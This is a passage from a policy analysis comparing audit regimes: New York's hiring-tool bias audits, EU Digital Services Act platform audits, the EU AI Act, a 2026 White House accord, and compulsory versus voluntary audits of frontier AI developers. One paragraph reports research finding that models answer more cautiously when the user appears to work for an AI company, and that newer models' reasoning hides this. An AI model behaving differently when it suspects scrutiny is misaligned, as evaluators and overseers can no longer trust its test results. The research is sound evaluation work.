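Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates ten business days' notice, according to *Pramana* (2026), a paper on checking the claims of AI agents. The city has enforced the law since 5 July 2023.

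The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. A group's selection rate is the share of its candidates whom the tool selects. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to an employer whose tool selects 400 men and 300 women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these with sex.

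American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so this employer could publish the 0.75 and keep using the tool. But federal discrimination law still applies, and the published figure could help a rejected woman who sues, which gives an employer with a low ratio a reason not to publish it.

Pooling can also hide an employer's low ratio, because city rules let several employers rely on one audit of their combined data. Suppose a second employer uses the same tool and selects 300 of its 1,000 male applicants and 340 of its 1,000 female applicants. Together, the two employers select 35% of men and 32% of women, which gives women a ratio of 0.91. Both can publish that figure, although the first employer's own ratio is 0.75.

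Audits under New York City's Local Law 144 test only for bias by race, ethnicity and sex (*Designing for Ethical AI*, 2026). They would not have tested for the age bias alleged in a federal case that the tutoring company iTutorGroup settled in 2023, which claimed that its software had automatically rejected older applicants. The city also leaves auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), by Galdon Clavell and González Sendino of the auditing firm Eticas, lists data reliability among the problems they met when collecting and analysing these audits. The paper also describes software that Eticas built for the same market.

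### Employers that decide the law does not cover them

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for published audits and notices to candidates. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8.

These figures cannot show how many employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city counts a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a conclusion based on other factors. A company whose software ranks 5,000 applicants and whose recruiter reads only the top 100 applications could say that the ranking is one of several factors and outweighs none of the others. The company decides for itself whether the law covers its tool and does not have to tell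 anyone what it decided. Outsiders cannot see how it weighs the factors.

If only 40 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, 45% of those 40 published an audit, but the share falls to 6% if 300 used one. Wright and colleagues call this problem "null compliance". It also defeats the argument that an employer that publishes no audit probably has a bad ratio, since outsiders can't distinguish an employer with nothing to audit from one hiding a bad result. The published ratios may be high partly because employers with bad ones decided that the law did not apply to them.

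Lara Groves and colleagues, in *Auditing Work* (2024), interviewed 16 experts and practitioners to find out why the law had worked poorly. Interviewees said industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool. Auditors struggled to get data, and people in the field disagreed so widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor that the researchers identified four auditor roles. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common each problem is, but these accounts are consistent with the small number of published audits.

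### What the city's enforcers missed

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with fines that start at $500. New York's State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reviewed its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective", as the law firm DLA Piper reported in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

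The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had received only two complaints in two years, and staff on the city's telephone line correctly routed only three of the Comptroller's 12 test calls, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology company's guide for employers.

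The Comptroller's office wrote in a newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), that the department found violations hardest to spot when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Complaints could not expose these employers, because applicants cannot complain about a tool they do not know is being used.

The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Firms that sell compliance services predict more investigations and penalties, but they profit when employers believe this. The city has also passed Local Law 25 of 2026 (New York City Council, *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*), which requires a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees but does not stop employers from deciding that they are exempt.

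Illinois instead regulates hiring tools through its Human Rights Act, which since 1 January 2026 has prohibited employers from using AI in a discriminatory way and required them to give notice that they use it (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). An employer there can be liable for a biased result even if the tool would have had a good published ratio in New York.

### How platform audits work under the Digital Services Act

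The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess and reduce the risks their services create, such as the sale of illegal goods or harm to children. Article 37 requires each of them to hire and pay an independent auditor at least once a year to check whether it complies with the Act.

The Act has some protections against conflicts of interest. Auditors may not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. They also may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result.

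The auditor gives a conclusion on each duty:

- **Positive:** the platform complied.
- **Positive with comments:** it broadly complied, but the auditor recommends improvements.
- **Negative:** it did not comply.

One negative conclusion normally makes the overall opinion negative. If the overall opinion is not positive, the platform has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. It must publish the audit report but may remove confidential information.

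The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 audits in the first round, published in late 2024. The other two went to smaller firms: FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia. Many of the auditors already had relationships with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds:

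| | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published report | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 84% | 83% |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Conclusions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

Readers learn very little from an overall opinion when more than four in five services fail. In 2025 only Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive opinion. The Commission had opened an investigation that May into whether Stripchat and three similar sites were protecting children.

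KPMG reports steady improvement in audit conclusions on individual duties. But KPMG sells these audits, and its percentages exclude duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. Changes in method can also look like changes in conduct. Wikipedia was the only service without a negative conclusion in 2024 but had the highest share of them in 2025, with the same auditor. That auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the Act, and KPMG applied it to every duty within the article, so a single failure could count several times.

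### The duties that auditors skipped

In the first round of audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's, according to *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025). The European Commission was investigating both companies, and the auditors said they could not form an opinion because the Commission might hold evidence they had not seen.

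The firms were following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. John Albert of the DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam, suspects that they also feared legal or professional trouble if the Commission later disagreed with them. Holznagel found nothing in Article 37 that allows an auditor to skip a duty for this reason, and EY had written that Facebook cooperated fully. The firms' argument would also apply to any audit, because somebody else might always hold contrary evidence.

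FTI, X's auditor, gave negative conclusions on how X assessed and reduced its risks, even though the Commission was already investigating how X handled them. For example, X claimed to have separately assessed the risks from its use of data but did not produce the assessment. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the investigation and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then hired BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*).

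The Act allows platforms to change auditors, and regular changes can protect independence. Only X and AliExpress, a Chinese online marketplace, changed auditors between the first two rounds, so switching to find a more lenient firm was not common. Still, X changed auditors after a critical first audit, and readers learned less about X's risks from the second report than from the first.

FTI has also kept Pornhub as a client after finding it non-compliant. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that in the third round, which was still incomplete on 1 December 2026, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub had again refused to verify every visitor's age, saying that this would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected that argument. The audit made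 the failure public, but Pornhub had not corrected it.

### Whether the Commission contradicted the auditors

Regulators' findings offer a way to catch false passes. The table compares what auditors concluded on a duty with what the Commission later found.

| Service and duty | Auditor's conclusion | Commission's finding |
|---|---|---|
| X: public archive of advertisements | X cited its audit in its defence | Breach; part of a €120 million fine |
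| AliExpress: assessing and reducing risks | KPMG gave none in 2024 | Breach; €550 million fine |
| Temu: assessing risks | No published audit by December 2025 | Breach; €200 million fine |
| Facebook: reporting tools and researchers' data | EY gave none in 2024 | Preliminary finding of a breach |
| TikTok: researchers' data | KPMG gave none in 2024 | Preliminary finding of a breach |

The case of X comes closest to a direct contradiction between an audit and a regulator's finding. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) has a section on X's argument from the conclusions of its independent audit, and the Commission found the breach despite that argument. X's reliance on the audit suggests that its auditor, FTI, was at least partly favourable on this point, though severe on others.

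The AliExpress audit failed in a different way. KPMG approved nothing that later proved false, but its report gave no warning of the company's breaches. The European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes failures to assess and reduce the risk of illegal, unsafe and counterfeit goods. According to Cyprus Mail's *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over DSA breaches* (2026), these breaches continued until at least June 2025, so they overlapped with the period in which KPMG had declined to give a conclusion.

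Temu, another online marketplace, based its 2024 risk assessment on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). Temu became subject to the extra duties later than the others, so its first audit report may not have been due by December 2025. Fakti's *EC* reports that Temu's plan for correcting the violations, which the Commission accepted in October 2026, must undergo an independent audit. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* describes the cases against TikTok and Meta, which owns Facebook.

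Researchers therefore cannot calculate a false-pass rate from the Commission's findings. They would need cases in which an auditor passed a duty and an authority later established whether that duty had been met. But the Commission investigates only some duties, and most auditors withhold their conclusions on those. By KPMG's count, the Commission had opened 15 investigations and completed three by January 2026. Because so few audit conclusions have been checked, the scarcity of contradictions is weak evidence that the auditors were right.

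Facebook users can choose a feed that does not rely on profiling them. EY examined the control and concluded that users could find and change it easily, but campaigners complained that the app did not remember the choice. In October 2025 a judge in Amsterdam, acting on a request from the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, ordered Meta to make the choice last for Dutch users. The ruling was provisional, and Meta said it would appeal. If the ruling was right, EY checked that the control was there without checking whether the choice lasted.

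### How deeply the auditors looked

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok assessed the same few duties. One duty is not to show children advertisements based on profiling, which depends on knowing who is a child. EY wrote that it had validated YouTube's way of telling minors from adults, but gave no method or accuracy figures. For Facebook and Instagram, EY accepted the age that users had typed in. Its reports on those two platforms were almost identical, although the platforms have different users.

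KPMG, TikTok's auditor, wrote that it lacked enough evidence to say whether users' choices had changed TikTok's recommendations throughout the audit period, and gave a negative conclusion. EY tested YouTube's controls without measuring how much they changed recommendations, and gave a positive one. If one platform fails because its auditor admits a limit while another passes on an unsupported assurance, readers learn more about the auditors than about the platforms. The researchers saw only the public versions of four reports, so confidential annexes may contain stronger tests.

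Solarova and colleagues trace part of the problem to methods from financial auditing, in which auditors inspect documents, interview managers and watch or repeat a procedure. These methods suit a payroll control that works the same way every month, but a recommendation system changes constantly and its records can be wrong. They cite a study of accounts that had never commented on a TikTok video. TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed these accounts with "You commented on similar videos." An auditor who trusted such explanations would be using false records to check the system. Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors run simulated accounts, for example of teenagers, and record which advertisements they receive.

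The platforms also helped set the standard they were audited against. Under its agreement with Meta, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation, so it tested Facebook against the text of the Act and Meta's own definitions. Meta defined handling a complaint without undue delay as handling it within 72 hours, and it began to count a user as a frequent offender at seven violations in a year. EY never said that a definition was too weak. The audit report that X (2025) published shows that X likewise took responsibility in the second round for determining which obligations applied to it.

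The same firms avoided judging algorithms. EY said in its YouTube report that it gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the algorithmic systems, and Holznagel found similar statements from KPMG and Deloitte. The Act's drafters had expected auditors to have the expertise and data to examine these systems, which create many of the risks the Act addresses.

The audits are also a weak basis for comparing platforms. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* reviewed how eight platforms were audited on their duty to let influencers label paid posts. All eight passed, although their auditors interpreted the duty differently and tested it with uneven rigour. KPMG found that some reports did not say how the auditors had tested each duty.

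The audits have still been useful. They revealed companies' internal definitions, such as Meta's 72 hours, which outsiders can now criticise. They also found specific failures, and in 2025 auditors gave 43% of services a negative conclusion on promptly telling people the outcome of a report of illegal content and how to challenge it. Better standards may help too. The Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and most companies now compare their practices with them, according to Scott and Jahangir. The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026) reports that the Commission began a wider evaluation of the DSA on 4 December 2026 and aims to finish by November 2027.

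### Where the EU AI Act requires an outsider

The EU AI Act relies less on outside auditors than the DSA does. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. For most of these uses, the provider assesses its own system and signs a declaration that it complies.

In some cases a notified body must do the assessment. Notified bodies are independent organisations that EU countries designate to examine a system's technical documentation and development (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025, *Can AI be Auditable?*). Providers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, need one if they have not fully applied the EU's recognised technical standards. AI that forms part of a medical device or another regulated product needs one if the existing rules for that product require outside assessment.

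If a company sells the same hiring tool in New York and Paris, its covered customers in New York therefore need an independent audit, but in Paris the company can certify its own tool. The European assessment covers much more, including data quality, accuracy and human oversight, but the AI Act does not require the company to publish it.

None of this has a track record yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission had proposed the delay largely because the technical standards were not ready.

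The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, but not to use outside evaluators. Signatories to the safety and security chapter of the voluntary code of practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for large-scale risks, alongside their own tests. They may skip this if the model is about as safe as one that has already met the code's requirements, or if they search early and find nobody qualified. A public call open for 20 business days can serve as the search. A developer that finds nobody still decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable, but must take the extra uncertainty into account.

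### How far the record applies to frontier developers

An auditor can calculate a hiring tool's impact ratio from the thousands of decisions it makes. Nobody can calculate one for a catastrophe that has not happened, so an auditor of a frontier developer has to make an adequacy assessment instead. The nearest equivalent in the platform audits is assessing compliance with the duty to identify and assess risks. In 2025, 32% of services received a clean positive conclusion on that duty, and auditors gave no conclusion for 18%. On the duty to keep the supporting documents, 87% received a clean positive conclusion. If frontier audits follow this pattern, auditors will be more confident about record-keeping than about risk assessment.

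But frontier audits may attract different auditors. METR has technical expertise that an accounting firm may lack, and it has been willing to criticise Anthropic. However, there are only a few frontier developers, so an auditor that lost one as a client would lose a larger share of the market than FTI did when X left.

Neither record shows whether audits made anyone safer. No study has compared hiring bias in New York with bias in a similar city without the law, and the platforms' reports measure compliance with duties, not harm to users. The audit requirements may have had an effect even where audits were shallow or missing, because some companies may have fixed faults in anticipation of one.

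The DSA may produce the first compulsory audit of a frontier developer's main product. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to comply with the extra duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. OpenAI will then have to pay for yearly audits, probably starting before the Illinois duty takes effect in 2028. The auditors will check compliance with duties designed for search engines and platforms, such as limiting illegal content and protecting children, so a favourable report would be little evidence that OpenAI could keep control of a more capable model.

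## Deciding whether to make audits compulsory

Illinois will require audits of frontier developers from 2028. Six large American companies have promised to hire auditors a year earlier, though no law requires them to. Legislators elsewhere can now compare a compulsory scheme with a voluntary one.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the name he told officials to use for AI from that day. Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. Other developers are free not to join.

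The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text, in which each company promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
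3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

An auditor who checks whether controls operate as intended is testing a company against its own intentions, which is closer to a compliance audit than to an adequacy assessment.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. According to the National Law Review, it sets no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies, and has no rules on auditors' qualifications or independence. It also does not require anyone to publish the results, so the public could learn less than HireVue's customers did, since HireVue at least released its auditor's report. The administration took a similar approach in June, when Trump signed an order asking companies to let the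 government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, down from 90 days in an earlier version. The order rules out using this scheme to create compulsory licensing, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the White House published some, after its AI task force had met the companies:

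- **By 31 December 2026:** each company forms its internal team, hires an external auditor and announces a roadmap for its technical controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** each company has minimum internal standards for those controls and "will aim to" hold a meeting of its board committee, in the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

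As Stan noted, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Companies also have to hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls that the auditors will check. If an auditor helps write those standards in the meantime, it will later be checking its own work.

The day after the signing, Zuckerberg wrote that the accord should give people more confidence that each company's technology would work as intended. No auditor had yet reported under it, so any confidence it created came only from the promise.

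The companies accept in the text that turning these steps into law may later make sense. The task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027, based on the 120 days mentioned in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

### What a law could add

Economists usually defend compulsory audits on the grounds that people outside the company benefit without paying. The accounting professor Clive Lennox makes this case in *Voluntary Versus Mandatory audits*, an article for Singapore's accountancy institute, ISCA. Lenders and possible investors can all use a company's audited accounts, but the company pays the full cost, so it may buy less auditing than society needs. Lennox adds that if few outsiders benefit, the argument fails and the owners should decide whether to have an audit.

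The argument for compulsory audits is much stronger for frontier AI developers than for small private companies. A lender that dislikes a company's accounts can refuse a loan or charge more interest, but people who would die in a catastrophe caused by a model may never have dealt with its developer.

A law also reaches companies that would decline a voluntary audit because they have something to hide. Defenders of voluntary schemes can answer that there are so few frontier developers that outsiders will notice who is missing. But a company can sign up and then agree on a narrow scope with its auditor, which outsiders won't notice if nobody publishes the scope.

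Laws also have gaps. Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, supports the FRONTIER Act but has found two in it. The bill reserves its adequacy assessments for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over three years, so a company that spent $30 billion on research before selling anything would be exempt. The bill also counts a model as "frontier" only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials could raise that number but not lower it. A developer that found a way to train an equally dangerous model with fewer operations might not be covered. King proposes that meeting either the revenue or the spending threshold should be enough, and that officials should be able to move the operations threshold in both directions.

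Competition gives companies another reason not to publish audits. If one developer publishes an audit that found a serious weakness while its rivals publish nothing, customers and investors will know only about that developer's weakness. The stakes are rising because OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). A law that made every developer publish would remove this disadvantage. The main difficulty is that an American law doesn't bind foreign rivals. Trump delayed the June order because he feared it would weaken the American lead over China. That worry applies mostly to rules that delay a release, since an auditor can examine a company's procedures while its engineers keep working.

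Audits under one law should also be easier to compare. The accord sets no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so the six auditors may assess different things. A shared law is not enough, however, because auditors can interpret the same duties differently, as they have in Europe's platform audits. Comparison would require a common method, but supporters of the FRONTIER Act see leaving the methods to competing verifiers as one of its strengths. Legislators will have to trade off comparability against verifiers' freedom to choose their methods.

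Making audits compulsory could also strengthen auditors in negotiations with developers. Brundage and colleagues found that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. In a voluntary scheme, a developer that dislikes an auditor's demands can skip the audit. In a compulsory scheme, it has to find another auditor, who will make the same demands if the law also specifies what auditors must see.

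This helps auditors as a group more than it helps any one of them, because the developer can still choose the most accommodating one. King expects competition to reward good work, since no developer wants a verifier known to be slow or incompetent. King also relies on the government to take away the licences of verifiers whose work is biased or shoddy.

### Why opponents say it is too early

The trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed the Illinois audit requirement as premature. They said there were no certified auditors, auditing methods or settled safety standards, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

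They are right about the standards. In August 2026 the nonprofit laboratory Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Krywko reports that older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user, but that newer models' reasoning no longer does. So an auditor cannot assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does with the public. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that the field does not really know how to solve this.

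The NYU Stern Center argues that Illinois's audit requirement is modest. The auditor checks whether a developer followed its own published framework, which doesn't require a settled science of AI safety, and the requirement starts almost 18 months after the governor signed the law. The centre expects the deadline to push people to develop audit methods, but technical standards for high-risk AI were not ready in time for the EU's deadline.

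The centre also concedes that some published frameworks are too vague to audit. A company cannot break a promise that it "may" seek outside advice, for example. An audit duty therefore needs a companion rule requiring developers to make commitments specific enough to check. The Institute for Security and Technology found a similar gap in OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal rules, which lists audits and severe-risk evaluations as duties although they depend on methods that still have to be developed.

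Good auditors are also scarce. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team. Few organisations could assemble such a team for a frontier developer. King expects a legal duty to draw people from AI companies, insurers and government safety institutes, because it would guarantee them work. That is plausible, but it would take time, and many of the recruits would be judging former colleagues. If the duty begins before there are enough auditors, developers will get late or poor audits.

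Cost is a weaker objection. If the FRONTIER Act's twice-yearly assessments cost a developer $5 million a year, that would be about 0.15% of the $3.3 billion a year that the smallest "very large" developer spends on development. The bill requires only a compliance audit from smaller "large" developers, which have spent at least $1 billion over three years. Even a $5 million yearly fee would be about 1.5% of average annual spending at that minimum. Delay would matter more if an auditor had to approve each release, but the bill leaves the first decision on release to the developer.

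A more serious danger is that compulsory audits become box-ticking and reassure people who should still be worried. The platform audits give some grounds for this concern, because the auditors were more confident about record-keeping than about risk. A developer that passed a compliance audit could present it as proof of safety, and a legal requirement would make the claim sound official. Voluntary audits have the same weakness, and it is harder to see, because under the accord a company could announce that it had passed without publishing anything for critics to read.

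Some critics also fear that the largest companies will write the standards. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to add requirements to its law on frontier developers, and an expert told Fortune (2026) that preventing harm might be only part of the company's aim. Because these proposals mostly exempt small competitors, a better reason for concern is that big companies could obtain a standard they already meet, rather than the usual suspicion that heavy rules keep small competitors out. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that modest ones mirroring industry practice became law while the most demanding ones stalled. New York's legislators removed an audit duty from the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier developers, after months of negotiation in which industry had much influence. Illinois kept its audit duty, with the support of Anthropic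 and OpenAI, but the audits test developers only against their own frameworks.

The accord has this problem too, because the six companies that signed it will meet to set the standards themselves, while a legislature can at least hear from other people.

### Who wants what

OpenAI supports compulsory audits in principle. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), its head of global affairs, wrote that OpenAI wants mandatory national safety rules that depend on what a model can do. The Star quotes him as writing that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". Less than three weeks later OpenAI signed the voluntary accord, which is consistent with calling for mandatory rules.

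OpenAI's position has also become more demanding. Its June blueprint called for a yearly third-party audit of compliance, as quoted by longform.social. Lehane has since told members of Congress that the company supports the FRONTIER Act's requirement that an independent body judge whether safeguards are adequate. But a spokesperson told CBS News that OpenAI had not endorsed the whole bill (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). The company also supports California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for auditors (Washington Examiner, *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*).

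Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, proposed that frontier developers should have to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. By October, Anthropic was showing members of Congress its own draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and a developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours.

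The draft drew criticism because it would override some state laws, including some on outside evaluation, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company would revise the text to clarify that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators. The commentator Zvi was not satisfied. He argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft fell short of the very strong federal standard that Anthropic itself had made a condition of overriding state law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

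In July 2025 Laura Bennett, testifying for the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed AB 1405, a bill that would create a register of AI auditors without making audits compulsory. She called the bill premature because nobody had objective standards for judging auditors, and warned that it would "breed distrust", according to an AI-written summary of the hearing, Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025). Her objection would apply more strongly to a law that made companies hire those auditors.

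Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects to what Congress would give up in exchange for audits under the FRONTIER Act. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, its president, Brad Carson, said the bill would override state laws immediately, while the market of private verifiers would take years to set up. There could be a period with neither state nor federal audits. Carson also questioned letting developers decide whether to release dangerous models.

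King, at the Foundation for American Innovation, wants the House to pass the bill with his two corrections. He values it because it doesn't fix today's technical standards in law. Fathom agrees, and wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

### What happened when Britain made audits optional

At the Californian hearing, the head of the Transparency Coalition said that businesses would not work without audited financial statements. British companies have tested that claim since 2004, when Britain raised the size limit below which a private company could go without an audit, and thousands could choose for the first time whether to have one.

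Lennox and Pittman, in *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits* (2011), used the change to voluntary audits to test whether compulsory audits had hidden information about companies. They followed 5,139 small private companies that had all been legally required to have an audit in 2003. In 2004, 3,440 (67%) kept the audit and 1,699 (33%) dropped it.

The most useful comparison is between the companies that kept their audits and the same companies a year earlier. An auditor examined their accounts in both years, so lenders had no more assurance about the figures than before, but they now knew that the companies wanted an audit. These companies' credit ratings improved, even after Lennox and Pittman allowed for changes in the economy and in each company's size and performance. The ratings of companies that dropped the audit fell significantly, but that fall is harder to interpret because those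 companies both lost the assurance of an audit and sent a bad signal.

In 2003, when audits were compulsory, companies that later dropped theirs paid an average of £4,270, and those that kept theirs paid £5,680. The difference remained after Lennox and Pittman allowed for company size and audit firm. ISCA's article concludes that the reluctant companies had been keeping the cost of the audit down. If lower fees bought less work, the companies that didn't want audits had been getting less thorough ones, although the study did not measure the work directly.

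In *Real effects of the audit choice*, Kausar, Shroff and White (2016) found that companies borrowed more, invested more and performed better when lenders and other outside financiers could see that they had chosen an audit. The effects were stronger for companies short of finance and weaker for those that could reassure lenders in other ways, as one would expect if the audit worked by reassuring lenders.

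These studies are good evidence that compulsion can destroy useful information, but there are several reasons why the result may not carry over to AI:

- Credit agencies check company after company, and they notice a missing audit. In Accountancy Age's *Unaudited accounts risk credit rating and wider economy* (2016), the agency Graydon warned that companies dropping audits were risking their ratings. Nobody rates AI developers in this way, and few members of the public know which ones have auditors.
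- A British audit followed established accounting rules, so lenders knew what the company had volunteered for. An "audit" of an AI developer could mean almost anything.
- Choosing an audit was informative because a third of the companies declined one. Zuckerberg said that the leaders of every major American lab had committed to the accord. If everybody signs, a signature distinguishes nobody.
- Better credit ratings show that lenders trusted the companies more. They do not show that the accounts were more accurate, and for AI the accuracy of the claims matters most.

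The accord could therefore have the weaknesses of both paths. Its members volunteered together at the White House, so joining reveals little about any one of them. The accord also lacks a common standard that would make passing an audit informative.

### When each path makes claims more believable

The earlier example of ten developers, seven of them sound, shows how strict compulsory audits must be for a pass to be more reliable than under voluntary audits. When six sound developers and one unsound one volunteered and passed, a published pass was right 86% of the time. If a law compels all ten to be audited, and sound developers pass 95% of the time, a pass is more reliable than that only if auditors pass fewer than about 37% of the unsound ones. At 37%, the chance that a pass is right is 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.3 × 0.37), or about 0.86.

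This assumes that two of the three unsound developers stay out of the voluntary scheme. If one of those two joined and also passed, a voluntary pass would be right only 75% of the time, and compulsory audits would do better even if auditors passed 70% of unsound developers. The case for compulsory audits is therefore stronger when unsound developers can more easily join a voluntary scheme and pass, and they can do so very easily if the scheme doesn't publish the scope or results of its audits.

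Voluntary audits make claims more believable when outsiders can see who has declined, when every participant faces the same questions, and when companies cannot hide a bad report. Companies can arrange some of this without a law. A signatory could publish its auditor's contract, or promise in advance to publish the auditor's conclusions. The British results suggest that a company might gain from doing so if its rivals did not, provided someone important to it was paying attention.

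Compulsory audits need different conditions. The law has to define what it covers by facts that officials can check, so that companies cannot exempt themselves as New York's employers did. Developers must make commitments specific enough for an auditor to tell whether they were broken, and there must be enough competent auditors when the law takes effect. Someone must also catch the superficial audits that reluctant companies will try to buy.

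A legislature can also combine the two by making compliance audits compulsory for every large developer and leaving deeper assessments voluntary. It could still require each developer to state whether it has had a deeper assessment, who did it and what it covered. Developers that volunteered would then stand out, as the British companies did, and readers could draw their own conclusions about a company that stated it had none. This design is sensible while there is no accepted method for judging adequacy, but it would be a poor permanent one because the developers least likely to volunteer may be the ones that most need the assessment. The law could therefore set a date for making the deeper assessment compulsory and require an independent check beforehand that enough auditors can do the work.

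## Writing the audit duty: who, against what standard, how often

A legislature that makes audits compulsory has to decide which developers need one, what standard auditors judge them against, and how often audits take place. Lawmakers can use one enacted law, in Illinois, and bills in Congress and New York as models.

Earlier attempts to require audits failed. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits. California legislators later removed an audit duty from SB 53, the frontier AI law he signed, and New York legislators cut one from the RAISE Act.

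### What Illinois requires

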